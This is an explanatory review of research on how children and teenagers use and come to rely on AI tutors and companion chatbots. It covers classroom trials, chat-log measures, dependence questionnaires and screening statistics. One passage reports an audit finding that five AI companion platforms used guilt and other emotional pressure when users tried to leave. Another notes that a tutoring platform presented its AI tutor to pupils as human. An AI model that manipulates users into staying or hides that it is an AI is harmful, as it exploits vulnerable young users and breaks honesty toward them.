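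The evidence on pupils' feelings came from four focus groups with their teachers, who described children rushing to class and pressing for more time with Gemini. Eight teachers mentioned this kind of excitement, but the researchers grouped it under "AI and other technology", which included a wish to use the tablets. One teacher recalled pupils asking to "play with the lab". The devices may have attracted pupils as much as the tutor did. To separate the two, the researchers could have given the comparison classes tablets with ordinary maths software and asked all the pupils which lessons they wanted to repeat.

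The researchers also had another Gemini model classify the pupils' conversations. By volume, about 91% of the conversation was aimed at building skills and 5% at getting answers. Teachers wrote the opening prompts for pupils to type, however, so some of the good questions were the teachers' own. The share aimed at getting answers fell from 25% in the first week to 1% in the eighth, then rose to 6% in the short final week. Pupils may have developed better habits or learned that asking for answers rarely worked, since only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't check whether those who asked for answers learned less.

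### Khan Academy's tutor in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied a tutor that pupils could ignore, whereas teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the tutor. The study took place in 18 middle schools, in daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind in maths. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks questions and gives hints but withholds answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools included other practice software.

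Over two years, the programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year among all the pupils researchers assigned to it, including those who caught up and left the sessions. The estimate for pupils who took part for the whole of the second year was 0.14, the figure Khan Academy's founder prefers in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* (Khan). By either estimate, the gains were similar to those from the platform without an AI tutor.

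Pupils did not use Khanmigo often. The researchers matched Khanmigo messages to the exercise records of 563 pupils in the second year. About 96% had messaged it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. The table shows the kinds of messages pupils sent.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
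| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort messages, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Messages about something else | 9.3% |

The largest category is hard to interpret because a pupil who types "48" may be making minimal effort or may be giving exactly the answer Khanmigo's question called for. The table also can't show how often pupils tried to get answers out of the tutor, because it groups those requests with "idk" and plain yes or no replies.

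Oreopoulos and Low measured test scores and use, but not whether pupils liked or trusted Khanmigo. They suggest that pupils avoided help or lacked interest in learning. Both are plausible, but a pupil who doesn't message the tutor after a mistake may have spotted the error, may find the chat slow or may prefer to ask the teacher, who is in the room with a small group. Pupils sent no more messages after Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, so a hidden button was not the main obstacle. One pupil wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "just give me it I already got it wrong", which sounds more like discouragement than laziness. Asking pupils "Why didn't you ask for help?" after some of their mistakes would have shown how common each reason was.

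Trust in an AI tutor is even harder to study if pupils think the tutor is a person. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. As Oreopoulos and Low explain, the platform presented the tutor as human, and an expert checked each message the AI drafted before sending it. Pupils learned at least as well as with human tutors alone. But any trust or rapport they felt was toward someone they believed was human, and it might have been weaker or stronger if they had known about the AI.

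### Taking the tutor away

Scores earned with a tutor's help combine what the pupil can do with what the tutor can do. To separate them, researchers need to remove the tutor:

1. Pupils take a short test without the tutor, to show what they already know.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to practise with the tutor or without it.
3. Pupils predict how well they will do alone.
4. Everyone takes a test on similar problems without any help.
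5. They take another test a week or more later, to show whether the learning lasted.

This is a test of learning, and it doesn't show whether a child misses the tutor (see "Study designs that could detect unhealthy dependence").

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which involved nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised it and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only books and notes. Others also had either an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4 or a guarded tutor based on the same model. The researchers told the guarded tutor to give hints without revealing the full answer, and supplied it with correct solutions and teachers' notes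 on common mistakes.

The table shows the comparison group's average scores, and the scores that the estimated effects imply for the other two groups.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with books and notes alone, the unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five percentage points. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not improve exam scores. A company that published only the guarded tutor's practice results could truthfully report a large improvement even though pupils had learned nothing extra.

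The pupils did not notice this. When Bastani and colleagues surveyed them after each session, those with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better. Pupils' own sense of how much a tutor has taught them therefore measures their confidence, and researchers shouldn't use it to measure learning.

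The researchers conclude that most pupils were copying the chatbot's answers without trying to understand them. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors of reasoning lowered pupils' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam questions. If pupils had studied the faulty reasoning, they would probably have repeated it in the exam. The messages they sent the chatbot are also consistent with copying. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, but copying a correct answer still gives a pupil no practice in working it out.

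The guarded tutor gave hints instead of answers and also had the correct solutions, so the experiment doesn't show which safeguard accounts for its advantage over the chatbot. The exam came right after practice, so it can't show what pupils remembered later.

A larger experiment tested younger pupils after a delay. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 Tennessee middle-school pupils to receive either AI help or only the usual support of a maths practice program. Some pupils had to master each step before moving on. Pupils practised one of two topics and took a test on both about a week later (Liut, Oreopoulos and Sangu, 2026, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice*). Scores on the unpractised topic help to show how much of a pupil's score on the other topic came from practice.

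Oreopoulos and colleagues found that pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right and recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Combining AI with the mastery rule produced the most encouraging results on the later test, although even these gains were only marginally significant. The study compared structured AI help with ordinary software, so it does not directly replicate the Turkish experiment. It suggests that a well-designed tutor may help a little, but does not show whether an unrestricted chatbot would harm younger pupils as it did the older ones.

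Pupils may also rely too much on a tutor even when they know they learn less that way. Knowledge at Wharton describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved less than half as much as a comparison group. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on both this study and the Turkish one, wanted to know why students overuse such help even when they understand that it holds them back. Showing pupils their unaided scores might help those who haven't noticed the effect. It would do less for those who know about it and ask anyway, whose behaviour is closer to dependence.

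### How logs reveal reliance

A removal test can show that a pupil learned little, but not what the pupil was doing during practice. A tutor's logs can fill this gap with three simple measures:

- **Time before asking for help.** This runs from when a problem appears to the pupil's first request. The median is better than the average, because one long trip to the toilet can distort an average.
- **Share of problems attempted first.** An attempt counts if the pupil enters an answer or a step of working before asking for anything.
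- **Answer requests compared with hint requests.** "What's the answer?" is an answer request, and "What should I do with the brackets?" is a hint request.

In an invented example, two pupils, Freya and Omar, practise the same 20 problems with a tutor that can give hints or answers. Before and after practising, they each take a test of 20 similar problems without the tutor.

| | Freya | Omar |
|---|---|---|
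| Correct before practice, without the tutor | 6 | 6 |
| Correct during practice, with the tutor | 16 | 16 |
| Attempted before asking for help | 15 | 3 |
| Median time before asking | 95 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Hint requests | 9 | 2 |
| Answer requests | 1 | 14 |
| Correct the next day, without the tutor | 14 | 7 |

Freya and Omar each got 10 more practice problems right with the tutor than they had before. Without it, Freya still got 8 more right than before, but Omar got only 1 more. Omar may have kept less of his gain because he asked for the answer in 14 of his 16 requests to the tutor, while Freya did so in 1 of her 10. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think they were doing equally well.

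With tests this short, the final scores alone don't rule out chance. If the two pupils had learned equally well, a gap of at least seven problems in either direction would still occur about 4% of the time. The case against Omar's way of practising is stronger because the logs are consistent with the test results, and it would be stronger still if the pattern held across several topics.

None of the log measures is reliable on its own. Omar could enter a random number before each request and appear to attempt every problem. A long delay may mean that a pupil is thinking or is distracted. A pupil who asks for the answer after three honest attempts may be sensibly learning from a worked solution. Logs also don't record help from elsewhere, so a pupil using a guarded tutor may appear to work independently while getting answers from a chatbot in another window. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher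 and a member of staff watched for this.

How researchers count requests can change the result. Suppose a pupil sends 20 messages, 19 showing their own working and one asking for the answer. A count of messages would put answer-seeking at 5%. Bastani and colleagues would class the whole conversation as superficial because it contained a request for the answer. Google classified each conversation by a single overall aim, so this one would probably count as building skills.

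Google also gave longer conversations more weight. If ten pupils each get an answer and leave after 4 messages, and ten others each work through a problem in 36, half of the conversations are about getting answers. But they contain only 40 of the 400 messages, so the published figure would be 10%. Researchers should report the share of conversations as well as the share of messages, because the share of messages alone underrepresents pupils who take an answer and leave.

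Even imperfect logs are better than asking pupils how they study. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built. Yet surveys in which students describe their own habits show little change.

### Reading partners for younger children

A four-year-old is more likely to use a conversational reading partner than a maths tutor. A reading partner is a voice assistant, app or robot that reads a story aloud, stops to ask questions such as what might happen next, and responds to the child's answers. The child can't type a request for help, so researchers have to measure engagement and reliance differently.

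Time spent with the product is the easiest thing to measure, but it shows little about learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study by Robinson and colleagues (2026) of an AI literacy platform in US elementary schools. Although the children had time set aside for it, they used it for only minutes a week. Encouragement from human tutors increased their use but not their achievement. Researchers also can't tell from usage time whether a child enjoys the product or is just doing what an adult asked.

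Researchers should measure rapport separately, for example with the closeness tasks used with the storytelling robot Tega. A child who feels close to a reading partner may talk to it more, but not necessarily about the book. For example, a partner might ask two children, Rosa and Sami, ten questions each about a fox who can't sleep. Rosa answers three and spends the rest of the time telling it about her dog. Sami answers nine, each in one word, and says nothing else. Rosa would look more engaged if researchers counted words, but Sami would if they counted answers. Researchers should therefore count talk about the story separately from other talk, which may be a better sign of rapport.

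Neither count shows which children understood the story, but a version of the removal test can. The next day, an adult who wasn't there gives each child the pictures and asks them to tell the story, without the partner to prompt them. Each child should also hear the same voice read another story without asking questions. Half of the children should hear the version with questions first, and each story should be read with questions to some children and without them to others. If the children remember more of the story read with questions, the conversation probably helped. Having a parent read and ask the same questions would show whether the AI does as well as the person who might otherwise be reading.

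Small children can also get answers without asking for them. If the tutor supplies the answer after five seconds of silence, a child may learn to wait. The log should record how long each silence lasts and who ends it. But the child may be thinking, feeling shy, or answering too quietly for the microphone, so researchers should check some silences against a recording before counting them as reliance.

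## Telling dependence from fondness

Dependence requires both difficulty stopping and harm. A child who waits for an AI tutor to supply the answer has a poor study habit, but may have no trouble closing the app. A boy who cries when his talking bear goes away for repair, but sleeps, plays and learns as usual, is fond of the bear and perhaps attached to it. A girl who stays up late with a chatbot for a week of the holidays loses sleep, but she isn't dependent if she stops easily when term starts.

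### Six signs and their innocent look-alikes

Teenagers have given some of the most detailed accounts of what dependence feels like. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who indicated they were 13 to 17. The researchers searched for words such as "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit", so the posts illustrate signs of dependence but can't show how common they are. The researchers also paraphrased the posts to protect the teenagers' identities, so the quotations below are not the teenagers' exact words.

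Distress when the AI is unavailable matters only if it is out of proportion. A toddler may scream for half an hour when their comfort blanket is in the wash, and most parents think little of it. The toddler may well be attached to the blanket, but it usually helps them sleep. One teenager on the forum, however, was afraid to fall asleep in case a chatbot "lover" had gone by morning. Researchers should check how long the distress lasts, whether another comfort helps and whether the child copes better next time. They should also note how the AI became unavailable, because someone of any age may grieve when a company deletes a favourite character without warning, but might calmly manage a planned day without it.

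Failed attempts to cut down are stronger evidence of dependence, if the child was the one trying. In 60 of the posts, teenagers were frustrated with their own use, often because they couldn't stop, and 15 posts described quitting and going back. A six-year-old who keeps breaking a parent's rule about the tablet looks similar but may never have wanted to stop. Young children rarely set limits for themselves, so their failures to cut down may reflect how the family handles rules more than how the child feels about the AI.

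Of the six signs, lost sleep or play is the closest to harm. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. But a child with an exciting new book may also read until midnight, and a child who can't sleep may talk to a chatbot because they are already awake. Comparing nights with and without the AI would help separate these explanations. When a child plays less, it is important to ask what replaced the play. One teenager gave up drawing and writing fan fiction and put the ideas into a chatbot instead, while another found a new hobby when they started a comic based on the chatbot's story.

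Many small children tell a teddy or an imaginary friend about a bad dream, so preferring an AI when hurt or afraid may also be harmless. Axios reports that Aura, an online safety company, calls AI "the new imaginary friend". The comparison is only partly right, because a child makes up an imaginary friend's words and can end the game at any time. De Freitas cites an audit of five AI companion platforms that all used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when people tried to leave. Researchers should therefore record what the AI does when the child wants to go, and whether the child still turns to a person when something serious happens.

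Older children may choose an AI simply because a question is embarrassing. When Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds who they would go to first about their health or body, 12% chose a chatbot over an adult, as did 27% of those who used AI daily.

Withdrawal from people is worrying mainly when it is a change in the child's behavior. One teenager, for example, had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to Character.AI. A shy child, or one who has just moved to a new school, may spend just as much time alone for other reasons. It helps to ask about invitations, since a child who used to accept them but now turns them down to stay with a chatbot has withdrawn, while one who never receives any may simply be lonely.

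Hiding use is the weakest sign of dependence. One teenager kept quiet about it "because I know I'd be judged", and a twelve-year-old might hide a diary for the same reason. Keeping the content of conversations private is normal at that age. Lying about how long they lasted, or getting up at night to continue them, is a stronger sign because it suggests that the child knows there is a problem and carries on anyway.

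A reasonable working rule for dependence would require at least one sign that the child can't stop and at least one sign of harm, both lasting several weeks. Nobody seems to have tested it with children who use AI, but it would at least exclude the boy with the bear.

### Questionnaires for parents, teenagers and adults

The most widely used questionnaire for children under 12 is the Problematic Media Use Measure, which asks parents about screens in general. *Development and Validation of the Problematic Media Use Measure*, by Domoff and colleagues, adapts its questions from nine criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers first tested the questions on 291 mothers of children aged 4 to 11. Brigham Young University's *Problematic Media Use* lists the criteria in plain words, including constantly thinking about media, being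 upset without it, losing interest in other activities, lying about use, and having trouble with friends or school.

The short form has nine statements, which parents rate from 1 to 5. *The Impact of Parental Media Attitudes and Mediation Behaviors* gives examples such as "It is hard for my child to stop using screen media". The child's score is the average of the nine ratings, and this can conceal the difference between fondness and harm. Suppose that two parents each give three statements a 5 and the other six a 1. Both children score

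(3 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 9 = 2.33

A child who constantly thinks about a toy, finds it hard to stop playing with it and gets upset without it may just love it. If a parent instead reports lost hobbies, lying and trouble at school, the child probably needs help. Researchers should therefore report answers to the statements about harm separately from the rest.

*Association between the Taq1A polymorphism and problematic media use in preadolescent children* points out that the questionnaire also has no established cut-off. It can show that one child scores higher than another, but not which children have a problem. It may also miss AI toys altogether, because a talking bear has no screen. Replacing "screen media" with "the talking bear" would be easy, but researchers would have to test the new version.

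Researchers disagree about whether the Problematic Media Use Measure suits preschoolers. In *Validating the Problematic Media Use Measure in Preschool-Aged Children*, Emond, Carlson and colleagues compared scores with children's screen use, pestering for screens and control of their emotions. But in *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years*, Selak, Horvat and Žmavc (2025) argue that some of the measure's content, such as losing a relationship or doing worse at school because of media, doesn't suit this age. They reviewed 18 questionnaires and found none that was comprehensive, reliable and valid for children this young. From about age eight, children can answer questions themselves as well. According to *Problematic Media Use among Children up to the Age of 10*, such questionnaires are mostly completed by parents in studies where the average age is three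 or six, and by children where it is eight or ten.

Questionnaires about AI itself are mostly for people older than children. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of which involved college or university students. Many researchers had adapted existing scales for social media or smartphone use, and one study had taken seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another study combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" in one score. The first statement is about control and the second is about closeness, so someone who was very fond of ChatGPT could score highly without having trouble stopping.

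Wei and colleagues measure teenagers' emotional dependence with five items about turning to chatbots for comfort, relief and understanding. *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots* reports that scores on this scale correlated at .67 with a general measure of chatbot dependence, so the two shared about 45% of their variation. Wei and colleagues say their results support using the scale for screening, but agreement with another questionnaire can't show how many high-scoring teenagers are unable to stop or are coming to harm. Researchers would have to compare the scores with careful interviews to find that out.

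*Adaptation of the AIlessphobia Scale in Education* tests another scale on 1,905 Spanish pupils aged 11 to 14. "AIlessphobia" means fear of being without AI, and the word is modelled on "nomophobia", the fear of being without a phone. The researchers suggest that a score above 36 could indicate a problem. Only 64% of the pupils had used AI, and they used it mainly for schoolwork, so a high score may have more to do with homework than with a companion.

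Adult scales describe emotional bonds in more detail. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people who were emotionally involved with an AI, then tested a 20-item questionnaire on 673 Chinese users aged 18 to 44. The questionnaire covers separation anxiety, confiding in the AI, believing that the connection is genuine, and romantic intimacy. The questions about romantic intimacy are enough to make it unsuitable for children.

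Chen and colleagues avoid treating a bond as healthy or unhealthy. Among users with an emotional bond, higher bonding scores correlated with a stronger sense that the AI made life better (.53), and only weakly with time spent per day (.27). People who love their AI may credit it with improving their lives whether or not it did, so the first result doesn't prove a benefit. But it would be wrong to use the bonding score as a measure of harm. The researchers also describe a scale by Yang and Oshio (2025) that applies the anxiety and avoidance of adult attachment to AI, and one by Banks (2026) that measures the quality of companionship with a machine.

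| Questionnaire | Who answers | Ages tested | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic Media Use Measure | Parent | 4–11; also preschoolers | Problems with screens in general |
| AIlessphobia scale | Pupil | 11–14 | Fear of being without AI |
| AI Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | Teenager | Adolescents | Turning to chatbots for comfort |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory | Adult | 18–44 | A strong bond, whether good or bad |

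None of the AI scales in the table is ready to use with children aged ten or younger. The closeness scales in "Measuring closeness and attachment by asking the child" suit younger children, but they can't show whether a child is able to stop using the AI.

### What surveys of teenagers actually asked

Estimates of how many teenagers rely on AI vary widely because the questions differ. Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can message or speak to at any time. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), this definition included general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as products like Character.AI. The table draws on summaries by De Freitas and by Robb, who co-wrote the survey.

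| What teenagers reported | Share | Why this isn't dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Had used an AI companion | 72% | Once was enough |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% | Use may be casual |
| Used one daily | 13% | They may be able to stop easily |
| Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% | Includes role-play and practising conversations |
| Had chosen one over a person for an important or serious conversation | About 33% | May have happened only once |
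| Found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends | 31% | Includes those who found both equally satisfying |

News reports overstated some of these results. Axios wrote that 72% of teenagers use AI for companionship, but the figure includes those who had tried an AI companion only once, for any reason. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026), apparently describing the last result in the table, referred to "many preferring AI to human companionship". But the 31% includes teenagers who had no preference, so the share who preferred AI must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Alabama Public Radio's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) covered the same survey and reported in its headline that teenagers still prefer human interaction.

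Narrower questions produce lower figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of the teenagers in Pew's autumn 2025 survey had ever used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, compared with 57% who had used them to search for information. These figures are consistent with the 72%, since a teenager may use a "digital friend" only for fun.

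More people seem to be seeking comfort from AI. Brain & Life's *How AI Impacts Youth Mental Health* cites a 2026 study in which nearly one in five teenagers and young adults used chatbots when stressed, angry or sad, up from one in eight a year earlier. But this isn't necessarily dependence, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice after a bad day may then talk to a friend.

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds came closest to asking about dependence. It asked how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month. Among daily users, 42% said very or somewhat hard, about twice the share among all users. Only 4% of all users said very hard. The survey's definition of AI also covered search summaries and writing assistants, so some of these children may have been thinking about the extra work of doing homework without AI, not about missing a companion. They were also only predicting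 how they would feel.

None of these figures combines difficulty stopping with evidence of harm, so they can't show how many teenagers are dependent, let alone how many younger children.

### Do addiction criteria mistake attachment for illness?

Namvarpour and colleagues sorted the forum posts using six features that addiction researchers often look for: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance (needing more of it over time), withdrawal, conflict and relapse. A nine-year-old with a new best friend could easily show the first four. She thinks about her friend all day, cheers up when they meet, wants longer visits and mopes when the friend goes on holiday. A questionnaire that counted these as symptoms would make an ordinary friendship look like an addiction.

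Dagnino and colleagues make the related criticism that most existing AI scales take their criteria from other addictions, and so tend to assume that problematic AI use works the same way, which researchers should be testing. The criteria are not settled for gaming either. Selak and colleagues note that the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder leaves out tolerance, withdrawal and deceiving others, all of which the Problematic Media Use Measure includes.

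Waiting for clear harm, on the other hand, could mean acting too late. A child who spends a year with a chatbot instead of classmates may find it hard to rejoin them. In 13 of the forum posts, teenagers described use that had started innocently and then grown. However, these posts came from people who already thought they had a problem. Many others may have started the same way and got bored, with no reason to write about it.

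Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Its main evidence is a risk assessment in which companions readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. That is a serious argument for restricting the products, but it would apply even if no child became dependent on them, so it doesn't show how to recognise dependence.

Selak and colleagues suggest looking for risky habits instead of addiction symptoms in order to act earlier. They argue that screening for symptoms comes late, because it would mostly find children whose lives the problem has already disrupted. If so, addiction criteria could both flag children who are merely fond of an AI and miss habits that lead to trouble. In studies of young children and screens, the habits most consistently linked to worse outcomes were starting very early, using devices before sleep and using them alone.

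A parent can keep a talking bear out of the bedroom at night without deciding whether the child is ill. This is a simple precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect because it comes from studies of screen use. Of the 95 studies in the review, 73 were cross-sectional: they measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether the habits came first. Researchers would need to follow children over time to learn whether the same habits lead to dependence on AI (see "Study designs that could detect unhealthy dependence").

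For now, it makes sense to act early on risky habits but to keep the word "dependence" for children who can't easily stop and are coming to harm. The word "addiction" adds little to that description and could lead a frightened parent to take away something that is helping the child.

### When an AI companion helps a lonely child

Global Voices' *Despite risks, Hong Kong teenagers turn to chatbots for counselling* (2025) describes Jessica, who lives in mainland China with her grandmother, goes to school in Hong Kong and was sad about not having many friends. Without a chatbot, a child in her position may talk to nobody. Several of the teenagers on the Character.AI forum also said they could tell a chatbot things they couldn't tell anyone else.

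Experiments, mostly with adults, suggest that such conversations help in the short term. De Freitas describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. Over a week, people felt better after each session, but the benefit did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had also met briefly in person. An AI companion may therefore be better than no company but less helpful than a classmate.

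Surveys of young people link AI use with loneliness. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports on 39,761 Canadian pupils in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships. By the study's definition, 57.7% of these pupils had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. After the researchers accounted for loneliness, schoolwork use and other factors, such problems were still 26% more common among pupils who sought emotional support from AI.

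The Ottawa study can't show whether distress leads children to chatbots or chatbots make distress worse. *I am here for you* makes the first explanation more plausible for at least some children. Adolescents who preferred the warmer of two chatbots had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the more neutral one or liked both. They had only read sample conversations, so those chatbots can't have caused their problems. But 58% of the whole sample had used a companion app before, so earlier use could have contributed.

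Lonely children will tend to score highly on any scale that counts seeking comfort from AI as a symptom of dependence, including children whom the AI is helping. It is more useful to ask whether a child is becoming more or less involved with other people. A boy who practises with a chatbot how to ask to join a game, and then asks a real child, is using it well even if he talks to it every day. If he practises for months without ever approaching other children, an adult should find out why.

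### What a screening test can and cannot do

Suppose researchers give a short questionnaire for dependence to 1,000 children, of whom 3% are truly dependent. It flags 80% of the dependent children (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity). These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure the real ones because there is no official diagnosis of dependence on AI to check a questionnaire against.

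| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged child is dependent is

24 / (24 + 97) = 0.198

or about one in five. The questionnaire sounds accurate, but dependent children are so rare that a 10% error rate among the other 970 produces four times as many false alarms as true ones. For half of the flagged children to be dependent, specificity would have to rise to about 97.5%. A child who isn't flagged is very probably not dependent (99.3%), but that was already 97% likely before anyone asked a question.

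The same questionnaire would work much better in a clinic where 30% of the children were dependent. Out of 1,000 children, it would correctly flag 240 and wrongly flag 70, so 77% of the flagged children would be dependent. Testing the questionnaire only on children already in treatment would therefore make it look far more useful than it would be in a school.

A follow-up interview can reduce the false alarms. Suppose a trained interviewer talks to all 121 flagged children and correctly identifies 90% of those who are dependent and 90% of those who are not. About 22 dependent children and 10 others would still be flagged, so roughly two in three would be dependent. This assumes that the interviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the questionnaire's. If the interviewer only repeats the same questions, the same children will probably give the same misleading answers. The interview should instead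 cover sleep, friendships and what happened when the child last went without the AI. The interviewer should also ask a parent, although parents and children often disagree (see "Asking parents and teachers").

Screens are also useful for studying groups, provided that researchers correct the results. The questionnaire flags 12.1% of the children, four times the true rate. If its accuracy is known, the true rate is

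(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.121 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03

Without this correction, a serious change could look trivial. If a new toy doubled the true rate of dependence from 3% to 6%, the share of children flagged as dependent would rise only from 12.1% to 14.2%.

A school or clinic could therefore use a screen to decide whom to talk to next, and researchers could use one to compare large groups. Nobody should use it to diagnose a child, tell parents their child is addicted or decide which children must give up an AI. Four in five of the flagged children would be falsely labelled, and some would lose a comfort that was doing them good. Tracy Vaillancourt, one of the Ottawa researchers, recommends responding to emotional use of AI with an open, non-judgemental conversation. This is also a sensible response to a high score, because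 it could help the 24 dependent children and is unlikely to hurt the other 97.

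## Study designs that could detect unhealthy dependence

Dependence develops over weeks or months, so a single session or survey cannot detect it. Early reactions to a new product also often fade. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. After one week and after two, the Replika group had a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group. By day 21 the difference was no longer detectable, which a one-week study would have missed.

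Surveys have a different problem because lonely children may seek out AI. People's Daily's *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026) describes a survey of 8,563 Chinese schoolchildren. Among those who used AI, 46.4% said they would confide their troubles to it instead of to the people around them, and 21.5% said they wanted to chat only with AI. The children in the second group may have given up on talking to people before they started using AI.

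Suppose that 100 of 500 children are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely children and 20% of the others start using a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. There will be 120 users, of whom 40 (33%) are lonely, and 380 non-users, of whom 60 (16%) are lonely. Users will be about twice as likely to be lonely because lonely children were more likely to start using the chatbot.

Asking how much children like the AI doesn't solve this, because liking it shows neither harm nor difficulty stopping.

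### Measuring from before first use

The simplest improvement is to start measuring before the child has the product. Researchers record sleep, mood, loneliness and time with other people, then repeat the measurements at fixed intervals after the child starts using the AI. This shows whether loneliness began before or after the child started using it. It also lets researchers compare each child with their own past, so they don't mistake a child who has always played alone for one who has withdrawn from people.

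Researchers often begin studying people after they have already started using AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys of 1,182 active Character.AI users, taken about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But everyone was already a user at the first survey, so the study can't show what they were like before they started.

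Only 439 of the 1,182 participants (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why the other 743 didn't answer. Some may have got bored, and others may have been doing badly. Of those who answered, 108 no longer used chatbots. Many people evidently stop, though the survey can't show how easy they found it.

Giving participants a brand-new product may not remove the influence of products they have already used. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already used AI companions to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain, unfamiliar chatbot. From the third week, their views of it began to converge with their views of their own companions. The researchers suggest that short weekly sessions could therefore stand in for commercial products whose data companies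 don't share. That may be too hopeful, because people who answer the same questions every week may settle into their usual answers. But the result is a good reason to ask at the start about every talking device a child has used, because a child who has chatted to Alexa since the age of two may treat a talking bear in much the same way.

The main weakness of repeated measurement is that children change anyway. A four-year-old may start school, drop a nap and make a first real friend within three months. Studies of adults have the same problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. As the researchers point out, everyone in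 the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In a three-year project described by Axios, a team led by Louis Tay at Purdue University will build its own conversational agents and track their effects on users' well-being and relationships. The project will still need a comparison group to separate the agents' effects from those of growing three years older.

### Random assignment to different versions

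If researchers assign the toys at random, each group should have a similar mix of lonely and sociable children, and all the groups will age at the same rate. For a talking toy, three groups would be best. The first gets the full companion. The second gets a version that answers questions and plays games but never calls itself a friend or asks the child to stay. The third gets the same soft toy with its speech switched off. Comparing the first two groups shows what the companionship adds, and comparing the second and third shows what the talking adds.

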